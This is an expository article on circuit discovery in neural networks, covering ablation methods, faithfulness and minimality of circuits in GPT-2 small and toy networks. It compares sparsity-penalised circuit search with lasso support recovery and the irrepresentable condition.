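# When a sparsity penalty finds a neural network's true circuit

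## Circuits, sparsity penalties and the problem of recovery

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Circuit discovery starts from one narrow behaviour of the model, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, and looks for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that accounts for it. Researchers first did this by hand, but many now use an algorithm that rewards agreement with the full model and penalises the circuit's size.

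A small part of a network can agree with the full model without being the part that the full model uses. A similar problem arises in penalised regression, which can find a short list of variables that predicts an outcome but did not generate it. Statisticians have proved theorems about when the selected variables are the ones that generated the outcome. How much of this theory carries over to networks depends on how a circuit is defined and how a search scores one.

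### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small, the model that most of this research uses, is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. That makes 156 components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how such components fit together. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the embedding (the vector that encodes the input) and all the outputs added so far.

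Write y₀ for the embedding and yⱼ for the output of component j. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, component i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + Σ yⱼ), where the sum runs over all components j upstream of i.

Each component's input is a sum, so each term amounts to a separate connection, even between components many layers apart. The edge j → i is the term yⱼ in the input of component i.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) counts 32,491 possible edges in GPT-2 small. The number is this high because each attention head has three inputs: a query and a key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies. Of these edges, 31,320 end in heads, 1,014 in MLP layers and 157 in the final output. The size of the search problem depends partly on how the researcher draws the graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in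 Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 edges in the same model, and 658,944 candidates once each edge is split into 64 directions.

A circuit is a subset of these components and edges proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the most studied example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

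Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass on that signal and steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents this circuit as a graph with 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's total.

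### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, a researcher runs the whole network on a prompt but ablates everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those signals with ones that should carry no information about the task. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives from it.

The replacement value can be zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice but is arbitrary, because later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed that average, so they used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's value with its average over a reference set. Their reference prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer.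 Averaging over these prompts preserves the information that a name is due but removes the information about which one. Resampling uses the component's value from a single other prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, as do Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The argument for resampling is that every component then holds a value it would actually take on some input.

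The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the true computation is known. Their program outputs the proportion of x's seen so far. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries information that the program needs, but only about token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling therefore replaces the signal with an equivalent one and makes the edge look useless, while zero ablation destroys the signal and makes the edge look essential. Earlier work had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and given lower scores to three search methods that resample. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three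 methods recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, which seems right.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's output. On IOI the 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues credit it with 87% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues write the score as a ratio:

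f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and a score of 1 that it matches the full model. The alternative that most automated searches use is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two complete probability distributions over the next token and equals zero only when they are identical. None of these numbers is a property of the circuit alone. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit by ablating edges rather than whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score came out well above 100%.

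A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that the model uses, as Wang and colleagues show with a thought experiment. In it, a model contains two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either of them does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet it describes only half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Under their test, for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the model without K. C₁ fails this test when K is all of C₁, because the circuit is then empty while the model can still use C₂ to give the right answer.

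The test matters in practice because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit, the best known in the field, with a naive version that leaves out several groups of heads, including those that take over when the main name-copying heads fail. Both were faithful, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 for the naive circuit and 0.46 for the full one. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. The full circuit passed those tests but failed the team's strictest one, in which they searched step by step for the most damaging subset to remove. Removing the subsets they found opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so by that test the full circuit is also incomplete.

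Checking every subset of 26 heads is impractical, so later methods run everything outside the circuit and check whether it can still do the task. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) builds this test into the search, with a penalty that pushes the rest of the network towards giving each answer equal probability.

### A price on every edge

With 32,491 edges there are 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number of nearly 9,800 digits. Automated methods differ in how they get around this, but most of them pursue some version of one objective:

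minimise D(full model, C) + λ · |C|.

Here D is the disagreement between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, averaged over a set of prompts, |C| is the number of edges or components in the circuit, and λ is the penalty per edge. Deleting any edge from the best circuit would raise D by at least λ, since otherwise the smaller circuit would have a lower D + λ|C|.

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output. It deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ. This amounts to a greedy descent on the objective above, with τ in place of λ. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead fix a target size and minimise the disagreement subject to it. They consider all edges at once by giving each a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that they adjust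 during training and round at the end to keep or drop the edge. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, their method found a circuit as faithful as one from ACDC, but with less than half as many edges.

The objective does not determine λ. Conmy and colleagues ran one penalised method at 32 values of λ between 0.01 and 250, each of which can return a different circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) likewise sweeps its sparsity coefficient on every task it studies. The penalty also works against completeness. In the thought experiment with two identical sub-circuits, keeping both doubles the penalty without improving agreement, so minimising the objective discards one of them, and discarding either gives the same score.

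Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. A better optimiser does not help with this, because the objective depends only on outputs and circuit size, not on the model's actual computation.

### Predicting well and selecting correctly

The lasso is the best-known method of penalised regression. Suppose that an outcome y follows a linear model,

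y = Xβ + ε,

where each column of X holds the values of one candidate variable over n observations, β holds the true coefficients and ε is noise. The support is the set of variables whose true coefficients are not zero. The lasso estimates β by choosing the vector b that minimises

(1/2n) · ‖y − Xb‖² + λ · Σ|bⱼ|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of each coefficient. A penalty on squared coefficients would only shrink them, whereas this one sets many of them to exactly zero. The case of a single standardised variable shows why. If ordinary least squares gives the coefficient z, the lasso returns zero when |z| is at most λ, and otherwise moves z towards zero by λ. The lasso selects the variables with non-zero coefficients, and support recovery means that this selection equals the true support.

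A model can predict well without recovering the support, as an example with two variables shows. Let x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99, and let y = x₁ + ε, where the noise ε also has variance 1. The support is x₁ alone. Predicting y from x₁ gives a mean squared error of 1, which comes entirely from the noise. Predicting y from x₂ alone, with its best coefficient of 0.99, gives an error of 1 + (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.02. So x₁ explains 50% of the variance in y, while x₂ explains 49% despite being outside the support.

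With limited data the order can even reverse. If the noise is normally distributed, x₂ happens to fit better than x₁ in roughly a quarter of samples of 100 observations, and the lasso then selects x₂ first as λ decreases from a high value. This barely affects forecasts in similar data, but it gives the wrong answer to an analyst who wants to know what drives y. In new data where x₁ and x₂ are independent, the forecast from x₂ has an error of about 2.98, worse than the 2.00 from always predicting zero.

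Support recovery theory gives conditions under which such mistakes are unlikely. The main one for the lasso is the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the relevant variables can reproduce an irrelevant one.

### Carrying the comparison over to networks

Statisticians have begun to propose applying their own methods to circuits. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of their field's open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) liken choosing a circuit to choosing variables, since both pick a few interpretable items from a very large pool. They describe a circuit hypothesis as a claim about a sparse subset of heads and MLP layers, and suggest adapting sparse regression with grouped penalties, graphical models and multiple testing to find and check such subsets. They offer this as a direction for research and prove nothing about circuits.

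| Regression with the lasso | Circuit search |
|---|---|
| Candidate variable | Component or edge |
| Coefficient | Gate, or the effect of an ablation |
| Outcome y | Output of the full model |
| Data set | Set of prompts |
| Support | The circuit that the model uses |

Some of the differences favour circuit search. The full model's output contains no measurement noise, because the same prompt always yields the same probabilities. A researcher can also intervene on any component, whereas an analyst with a fixed data set can only observe how x₁ and x₂ vary together.

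Other differences make the linear theory harder to apply. In the linear model, a variable contributes the same amount regardless of the other variables, but a network component's output passes through later components, so the effect of ablating it can depend on what else the researcher has ablated. The last row is the most doubtful, because support recovery presupposes one true β and nobody has established that a network has one true circuit for each behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits in GPT-2 that both solve IOI without error and overlap by 4.1%.

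## What could count as the true circuit

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, defines a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses". That definition combines two conditions that need not go together. Before anyone can say that a search recovered the true circuit, they have to choose what "true" means. There are at least four candidates:

- the planted circuit, which someone deliberately built or trained into the network
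- the used components, meaning every component whose signal affects the output when the model runs normally
- the smallest faithful circuit
- the class of all circuits that meet some stated criteria, such as a minimum level of faithfulness

### One network, four answers

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with six components for which these candidates come apart. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The components compute

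v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

and the output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ v₆. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output always equals x₂. To test a circuit, set every component outside it to 0. The circuit is faithful if the output still equals x₂ for all four possible inputs.

The smallest faithful circuit is {v₁}, which passes x₂ to the output. The used components are v₁ to v₅, because flipping any one of them while the rest of the network runs normally flips the output. Only v₆, which is always 0, never makes a difference.

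The planted circuit depends on the network's history. Suppose an engineer designed v₄ to hold a scrambled version of x₂ and v₂ to unscramble it, and the other components appeared as by-products of training. Then the planted circuit is {v₂, v₄}, which is faithful but shares no components with {v₁}. The class contains the 16 faithful subsets out of 64 possible ones, and a size requirement reduces that number.

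A sensible definition of a used component has to consider changes to several components at once, as well as one at a time. In the thought experiment with two identical sub-circuits, disabling either one alone never changes the output, so by that test the model would use neither of them.

The class has its own problem, because it contains more than one circuit for almost any network. Chen and colleagues call a model's circuit non-unique on a task if two different circuits both match the full model to within a tolerance ε. The XOR network meets this condition trivially, since adding the useless v₆ to {v₁} gives a second faithful circuit. Their stronger version also requires the two circuits to have little overlap, and {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} satisfy it. If the target is a class, a search succeeds by returning any member. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuit discovery as sampling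 from a class of interchangeable circuits.

### Building a network around a known circuit

When researchers plant a circuit in a network, they know the intended answer in advance. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that no established method yields unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so benchmarks rely on networks that researchers build for the purpose.

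The most direct construction is Tracr, the compiler used in the proportion-of-x's example. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. An elementwise operation, which transforms the value at each position, becomes an MLP layer. A select-aggregate operation, which averages the values at selected positions, becomes an attention head.

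The compiler first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable could take. It then translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-engineered MLP and attention blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies. Each variable gets its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Finally, the compiler converts the blocks into ordinary weight matrices.

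The model for the proportion-of-x's program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embedding, one records whether each token is an x, and one holds the running proportion. An MLP layer computes whether each token is an x, and an attention head then averages that value over the positions so far. The model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, because every block must contain one layer of each kind.

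Such a model contains few alternatives to the planted circuit, since whatever the program doesn't need stays empty. But Tracr only guarantees that the model runs the program, not that the program has no unnecessary steps. The compiler makes only a few basic simplifications, so a redundant step in the program can become a redundant component in the model. It assigns blocks to layers heuristically, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled models often have more layers than they need. The compiler may also reserve space for values that a variable never takes, so the planted circuit can include neurons that never activate.

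Compiled models also differ greatly from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. They build on interchange intervention training, an existing technique that pairs each step of the program with a component of the network. During training, they run the network on one input but replace a paired component's signal with its value on another input. They make the same swap in the program and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. In a network that passes this test, the paired components play the same causal roles as the program's steps.

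This technique never swaps the signals of unpaired components, so they can end up computing part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network with three nodes that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. Even if the network is perfectly accurate and the paired node responds correctly to every swap, the other two nodes can still affect the output. Their stricter version adds a second penalty for any departure from the correct output when an unpaired component's signal is swapped.

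InterpBench contains 86 such models, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The models have up to four attention heads per layer, more than the compiled originals, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they responded correctly to every swap of both paired and unpaired components in the validation data. Resampling components outside the circuit had little effect on the output, but it often had a large effect in models trained without the stricter penalty.

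Planting does not always succeed. Tan and colleagues applied the same training procedure to 30 more programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed their check.

Even when planting succeeds, the planted circuit may not be the only one that counts as true. The stricter penalty allows components outside the circuit to make contributions that do not vary with the input. Some of these components do matter under zero ablation, and Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may be "not entirely true", although they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The penalty also does not rule out a smaller faithful circuit inside the planted one. In the IOI model, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer, so the planted circuit includes every head in that layer even if only one head performs the computation.

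Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, met this problem in larger language models. They fine-tuned the models by training small added modules, and let examples of one chosen behaviour update only a designated set of units in those modules. Any circuit for that behaviour should then lie inside the set, but the training does not determine which of the set's units form the circuit. When they switched off the rest of the added modules, the behaviour survived in only 2 of 11 models, although all 11 sets contained a smaller circuit that reproduced it. Their explanation is that a set may include units that suppress the behaviour once the units outside the set are off.

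A planted circuit is good evidence of what the builder intended and, with careful training, of what the network uses. But it is a poor standard for judging a search for the smallest circuit, because a method can score lower for leaving out a component that the behaviour doesn't need.

### Grades of minimality

"Smallest" also has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, each stricter than the last, and all of them require the circuit to be faithful.

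| Grade | Condition | Qualifying circuits in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks faithfulness | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks faithfulness | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal. Without v₁ its output is x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0, and without v₂ or v₃ it is x₁ ⊕ x₂. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which is faithful, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The pair {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, since neither component alone produces x₂, but {v₁} is smaller. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly offer {v₁, …, v₅} as a circuit that reaches only the weakest grade. Removing any one of its components changes the output, so it is also locally minimal. The full network is a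 better example, because removing v₆ does not change the output.

The standard way to shrink a circuit is a greedy search that starts with the whole network, goes through the components in some order, and deletes each one if what remains is still faithful. One pass over n components takes n checks and always reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. The final circuit may not be locally minimal, because a later deletion can make a component kept earlier unnecessary. Repeating the passes until nothing more can be deleted guarantees local minimality, but can take up to n + (n − 1) + … + 1 checks, a total that grows with the square of n.

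A binary search takes far fewer checks, about log₂ n for n components. It removes the first half of the ordered components and checks whether the rest is faithful. If so, it tries removing more, and if not, it tries removing fewer. It ends with a circuit that is faithful but that removing the next component would make unfaithful, so the circuit is quasi-minimal. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the binary search needs 15 checks, a single greedy pass needs 32,491, and repeated passes could need up to 528 million.

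Extra checks don't always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, the greedy method deletes v₆ and then stops at {v₁, …, v₅}, whatever the order, because no further single deletion preserves the output. Repeating the pass therefore changes nothing. The binary search returns all six components if it removes v₁ first, but only {v₁, v₂, v₃} if it starts from v₆. Hadad and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many networks on which none of these three procedures reaches a subset-minimal circuit.

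Tests that researchers use on real circuits have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if, for each component v, removing v makes a large difference once some group K of the circuit's other components is gone. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván construct a model in which node A performs the task alone while two other nodes output the constants +1 and −1, which cancel. Under zero ablation, removing only one of the constants ruins the output. The three-node circuit therefore passes Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and so does the circuit containing only A.

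If a researcher merges the two constants into a single component, removing that component has no effect, so the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Whether a circuit is minimal therefore depends on how the researcher divides up the network as well as on the network itself.

### When adding components never hurts

In all these examples, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not, so adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful.

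Under monotonicity, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. Suppose a locally minimal circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit. By monotonicity, adding back all but one of the missing components would keep that circuit faithful. But the result would be C with one component removed, which is unfaithful because C is locally minimal. One greedy pass is also enough, because monotonicity ensures that a component that was indispensable when the pass reached it stays indispensable after later deletions.

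The usual tests are not monotonic. The 11 models of Masiak and colleagues are a practical example, since in most of them a circuit worked alone and failed inside the larger designated set. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by demanding much more of a faithful circuit. They combine two requirements:

- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of a set of images.
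- Patching robustness: the output stays within δ whichever values the components outside the circuit take, as long as some input in a given region produces those values.

The test is monotonic if the region for patching includes the region for inputs and the possible activations are "closed under concatenation". The second condition means that if one input produces some value in component a and another produces some value in component b, then a single input must produce both. Under these conditions, adding a component to a circuit that passes the test cannot make it fail, because the addition only replaces an arbitrary permitted value with the component's own value, and the circuit already worked for every permitted combination.

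That closure condition is hard to meet. Later components depend on earlier ones, so a mixture of values from two inputs often matches no single input. In the XOR network, for example, v₂ always equals v₃. If the test nevertheless let every component outside the circuit vary independently, any of v₁ to v₅ could flip the output when left out, so the smallest faithful circuit would be {v₁, …, v₅}. In this network, a strict enough test of faithfulness thus makes the smallest circuit the same as the set of used components, though it also makes the circuit five times as large.

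Hadad and colleagues certify both kinds of robustness with neural network verification, which proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region. For input robustness, they join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ. They tested this on small image classifiers, with neurons or convolutional filters as the components.

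When the greedy method checked only sampled inputs, its circuits were robust over the whole region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the data set. For patching, the circuits it found with zero or mean ablation were robust in 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits were robust in every case, by construction, and were not much larger. For input robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13. But each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Verification also remains difficult for transformers, and no comparable certificate exists for the IOI circuit or others like it.

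### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. For a monotonic test, Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest circuit indirectly, using what they call blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit includes at least one. When the test is monotonic, the blocking sets are exactly the groups whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness.

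A circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. If a circuit is not faithful, the components outside it form a blocking set that the circuit has no component from. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of components with at least one from every blocking set. Computer scientists call this a minimum hitting set, and good software exists for finding one.

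Suppose a behaviour needs component a and either b or c. The blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and every larger set that contains one of these. The minimum hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Both are cardinally minimal, so even the strictest grade can leave more than one answer.

The practical algorithm collects blocking sets of size one, then two, and so on, computing a minimum hitting set at each stage. While the collection is incomplete, the size of the hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of size three. In some runs the ordinary greedy circuit matched the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful. The search would be far larger on GPT-2 small, whose edges form about 5.7 trillion groups of three.

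### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network that forms a transformer's MLP layers. They proved that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces such a network's output on a given set of inputs is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally expect that no algorithm, current or future, can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem falls into a class thought to be harder still (Σ₂ᵖ), because even checking one candidate may then be intractable.

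Many circuit-finding problems remain hard even when the network is shallow, and many have no efficient algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal answer. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is the exception, because binary search does it in polynomial time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* responds to these results by dropping the minimality requirement altogether.

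These are worst-case results, so they don't establish whether the problem is typically this hard for trained networks. They do mean that a search that finds a small faithful circuit has usually not shown that it is the smallest. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues found a smaller circuit than ACDC did for IOI with many templates.

In small enough searches, researchers can settle the matter by testing every candidate. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tests sets of attention heads by replacing their activations with those from another prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. A set is sufficient if the answer does so more often than some threshold. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the smallest sufficient set had three. In each of the comparison models, exactly one pair was sufficient. All the models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, so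 models that behave almost identically can differ in the size of their smallest sufficient set. That size also depends on the threshold.

### "Smallest" and "actually used" are different claims

To show that a circuit is the smallest, a researcher has to rule out every smaller circuit, even though the model may never run those circuits in isolation. To show that the model uses a component, the researcher has to change that component's signal while the rest of the model runs normally. Neither result implies the other. In the XOR network, {v₁} is provably the smallest faithful circuit, but someone who took it for the whole mechanism would wrongly predict that flipping v₃ has no effect.

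Stricter tests of the circuit do not solve this problem. Masiak and colleagues accept a circuit only if it preserves the behaviour on its own and ablating it from the full model removes the behaviour. The circuit {v₁} passes both tests because it outputs x₂ on its own and the network always outputs 0 without it. But {v₂, v₄} passes both tests for the same reasons, and the two circuits share no components.

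Which target matters depends on the purpose. The smallest circuit may be enough for someone who wants a compact program that imitates the model on a task. Someone who wants to predict the effect of editing the model, or to be sure that no other part of it can produce a dangerous output, needs to know about everything the model uses or could use.

In regression, the support is the set of variables that generated the outcome, however many there are, so it corresponds to the used components. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ − x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are always equal. The support contains all three variables, but x₁ alone predicts y perfectly, so the lasso would discard the other two. A sparsity penalty favours small answers, so it can recover the support only when the relationships among the variables rule out a substitute with a lower penalty.

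## Correlated variables, weak effects and sample size

Statisticians know almost exactly which correlations between variables can make the lasso select a substitute for a relevant variable. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, reduced the question to an inequality about these correlations. If the inequality fails, no amount of data lets the lasso reliably recover the support, the set of relevant variables. If it holds, the lasso succeeds with enough data, and the amount needed depends on the number of variables and the size of the weakest relevant effect.

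### Deriving the inequality

Suppose that every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Write r = y − Xb for the residual, the part of the outcome that the estimate b leaves unexplained, and cⱼ = xⱼᵀr/n for the covariance between variable j and the residual. If bⱼ moves away from zero in the direction of cⱼ, the prediction error falls at the rate |cⱼ| while the penalty rises at the rate λ. At the lasso's solution no such move can help, so

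- cⱼ = λ · sign(bⱼ) for every selected variable
- |cⱼ| ≤ λ for every variable left out.

The lasso therefore always stops short of the best fit, because every selected variable still has a covariance of size λ with the residual.

Now suppose that the lasso has selected exactly the relevant variables, with the right signs. Let X₁ hold the relevant variables and X₂ the irrelevant ones, and let β₁ and b₁ be the true and estimated coefficients of the relevant variables. The matrix C₁₁ = X₁ᵀX₁/n contains the correlations among the relevant variables, and C₂₁ = X₂ᵀX₁/n contains those between irrelevant and relevant variables. Without noise the residual is X₁(β₁ − b₁), so the condition on the selected variables becomes C₁₁(β₁ − b₁) = λ · sign(β₁). Solving for the estimates gives

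b₁ = β₁ − λ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁).

The irrelevant variables stay out if |C₂₁(β₁ − b₁)| ≤ λ. Substituting for β₁ − b₁ cancels λ and leaves

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1.

Zhao and Yu call the strict version, with < in place of ≤, the irrepresentable condition. The check for each irrelevant variable is to regress it on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each coefficient whose relevant variable has a negative effect on y, and add the coefficients. Their sum, T, must lie strictly between −1 and 1. The condition doesn't depend on λ or the sizes of the true effects.

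Noise adds one term to each requirement:

b₁ = β₁ − λ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁) + u and |λT + v| ≤ λ.

Here u is the error that ordinary least squares would make if it used only the relevant variables, and v is the covariance between the noise and the part of the irrelevant variable that the relevant ones cannot reproduce. A relevant variable stays in the model if its true coefficient exceeds the shrinkage plus the noise, and an irrelevant variable stays out if |v| is at most λ(1 − |T|). So λ has to be large enough to exclude the irrelevant variables despite the noise, but small enough not to remove the relevant ones.

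Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, starts from the same two conditions and points out that if they fail without noise, there is little hope of success with it. The irrepresentable condition is therefore no looser for a network, even though its output has no measurement noise.

### Almost necessary and sufficient

Zhao and Yu count the lasso as successful only if it selects exactly the right variables and also gets their signs right. They consider an analyst who fixes λ in advance, knowing only the sample size, and a luckier one who can look at the results for every λ and pick the best. With a fixed number of variables, they prove two things:

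- If every |T| is at most 1 − η, for some constant η > 0, the analyst who fixes λ in advance succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow.
- If the luckier analyst is to succeed with a probability that approaches 1, every |T| must be below 1 once the sample is large enough.

These results leave out only the case in which |T| stays below 1 but approaches it as the sample grows, so Zhao and Yu call the condition "almost" necessary and sufficient. When the number of variables grows with the sample, they prove that the condition with the margin η is still sufficient if the relevant effects are few and strong enough. They did not find a meaningful proof that it is necessary in that setting.

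To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that T ≥ 1 for some irrelevant variable. Keeping it out requires λT + v ≤ λ, so v must be at most −λ(T − 1), which is zero or negative. But v comes from the noise and is as likely to be positive as negative, so the lasso fails at least half the time. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, state this bound for a family of designs with one such variable, and it holds for every sample size and every λ. If T > 1 and λ stays fixed, more data lowers the chance of success from at most a half to zero, because v shrinks towards zero as n grows.

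### An irrelevant variable that always gets in

Zhao and Yu illustrate the failure with three variables, the smallest number for which it can happen. They draw x₁, x₂ and e independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and set

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e.

This gives x₃ a variance of 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1 and a correlation of ⅔ with both x₁ and x₂. The outcome is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, so x₃ has no effect on it. They then trace the lasso's solution over all values of λ in a sample of 1,000 observations.

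With coefficients of 2 and 3, the total is T = ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, and the condition fails. As λ decreases from a high value, the first variable to enter the model is the one with the largest covariance with y. The covariances are 2 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and ⅔ · 2 + ⅔ · 3 ≈ 3.33 for x₃. So the lasso selects the irrelevant variable, x₃, first and never drops it.

In a very large sample, the optimality conditions give exact estimates for the coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ when λ is below ⅔. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. Without x₃, the other two would be 1.9 and 2.9, which predicts slightly better, with a mean squared error of 1.02 instead of 1.03. But the absolute coefficients would then add up to 4.8 instead of 4.7, and the larger penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. The penalty is lower with x₃ because one unit of its coefficient can replace ⅔ of a unit on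 x₁ and ⅔ of a unit on x₂, or 4/3 units in total. As λ approaches zero, the estimates converge on the true values of 2, 3 and 0, but the estimate for x₃ is never exactly zero. The lasso can therefore estimate the coefficients and predict the outcome to any desired accuracy while still selecting the wrong set of variables.

With coefficients of −2 and 3, the correlations among the variables are the same, but the total is T = −⅔ + ⅔ = 0. Adding x₃ would now reduce the penalty on x₂ by ⅔ of a unit and increase the penalty on x₁ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The lasso therefore leaves x₃ out and recovers the support.

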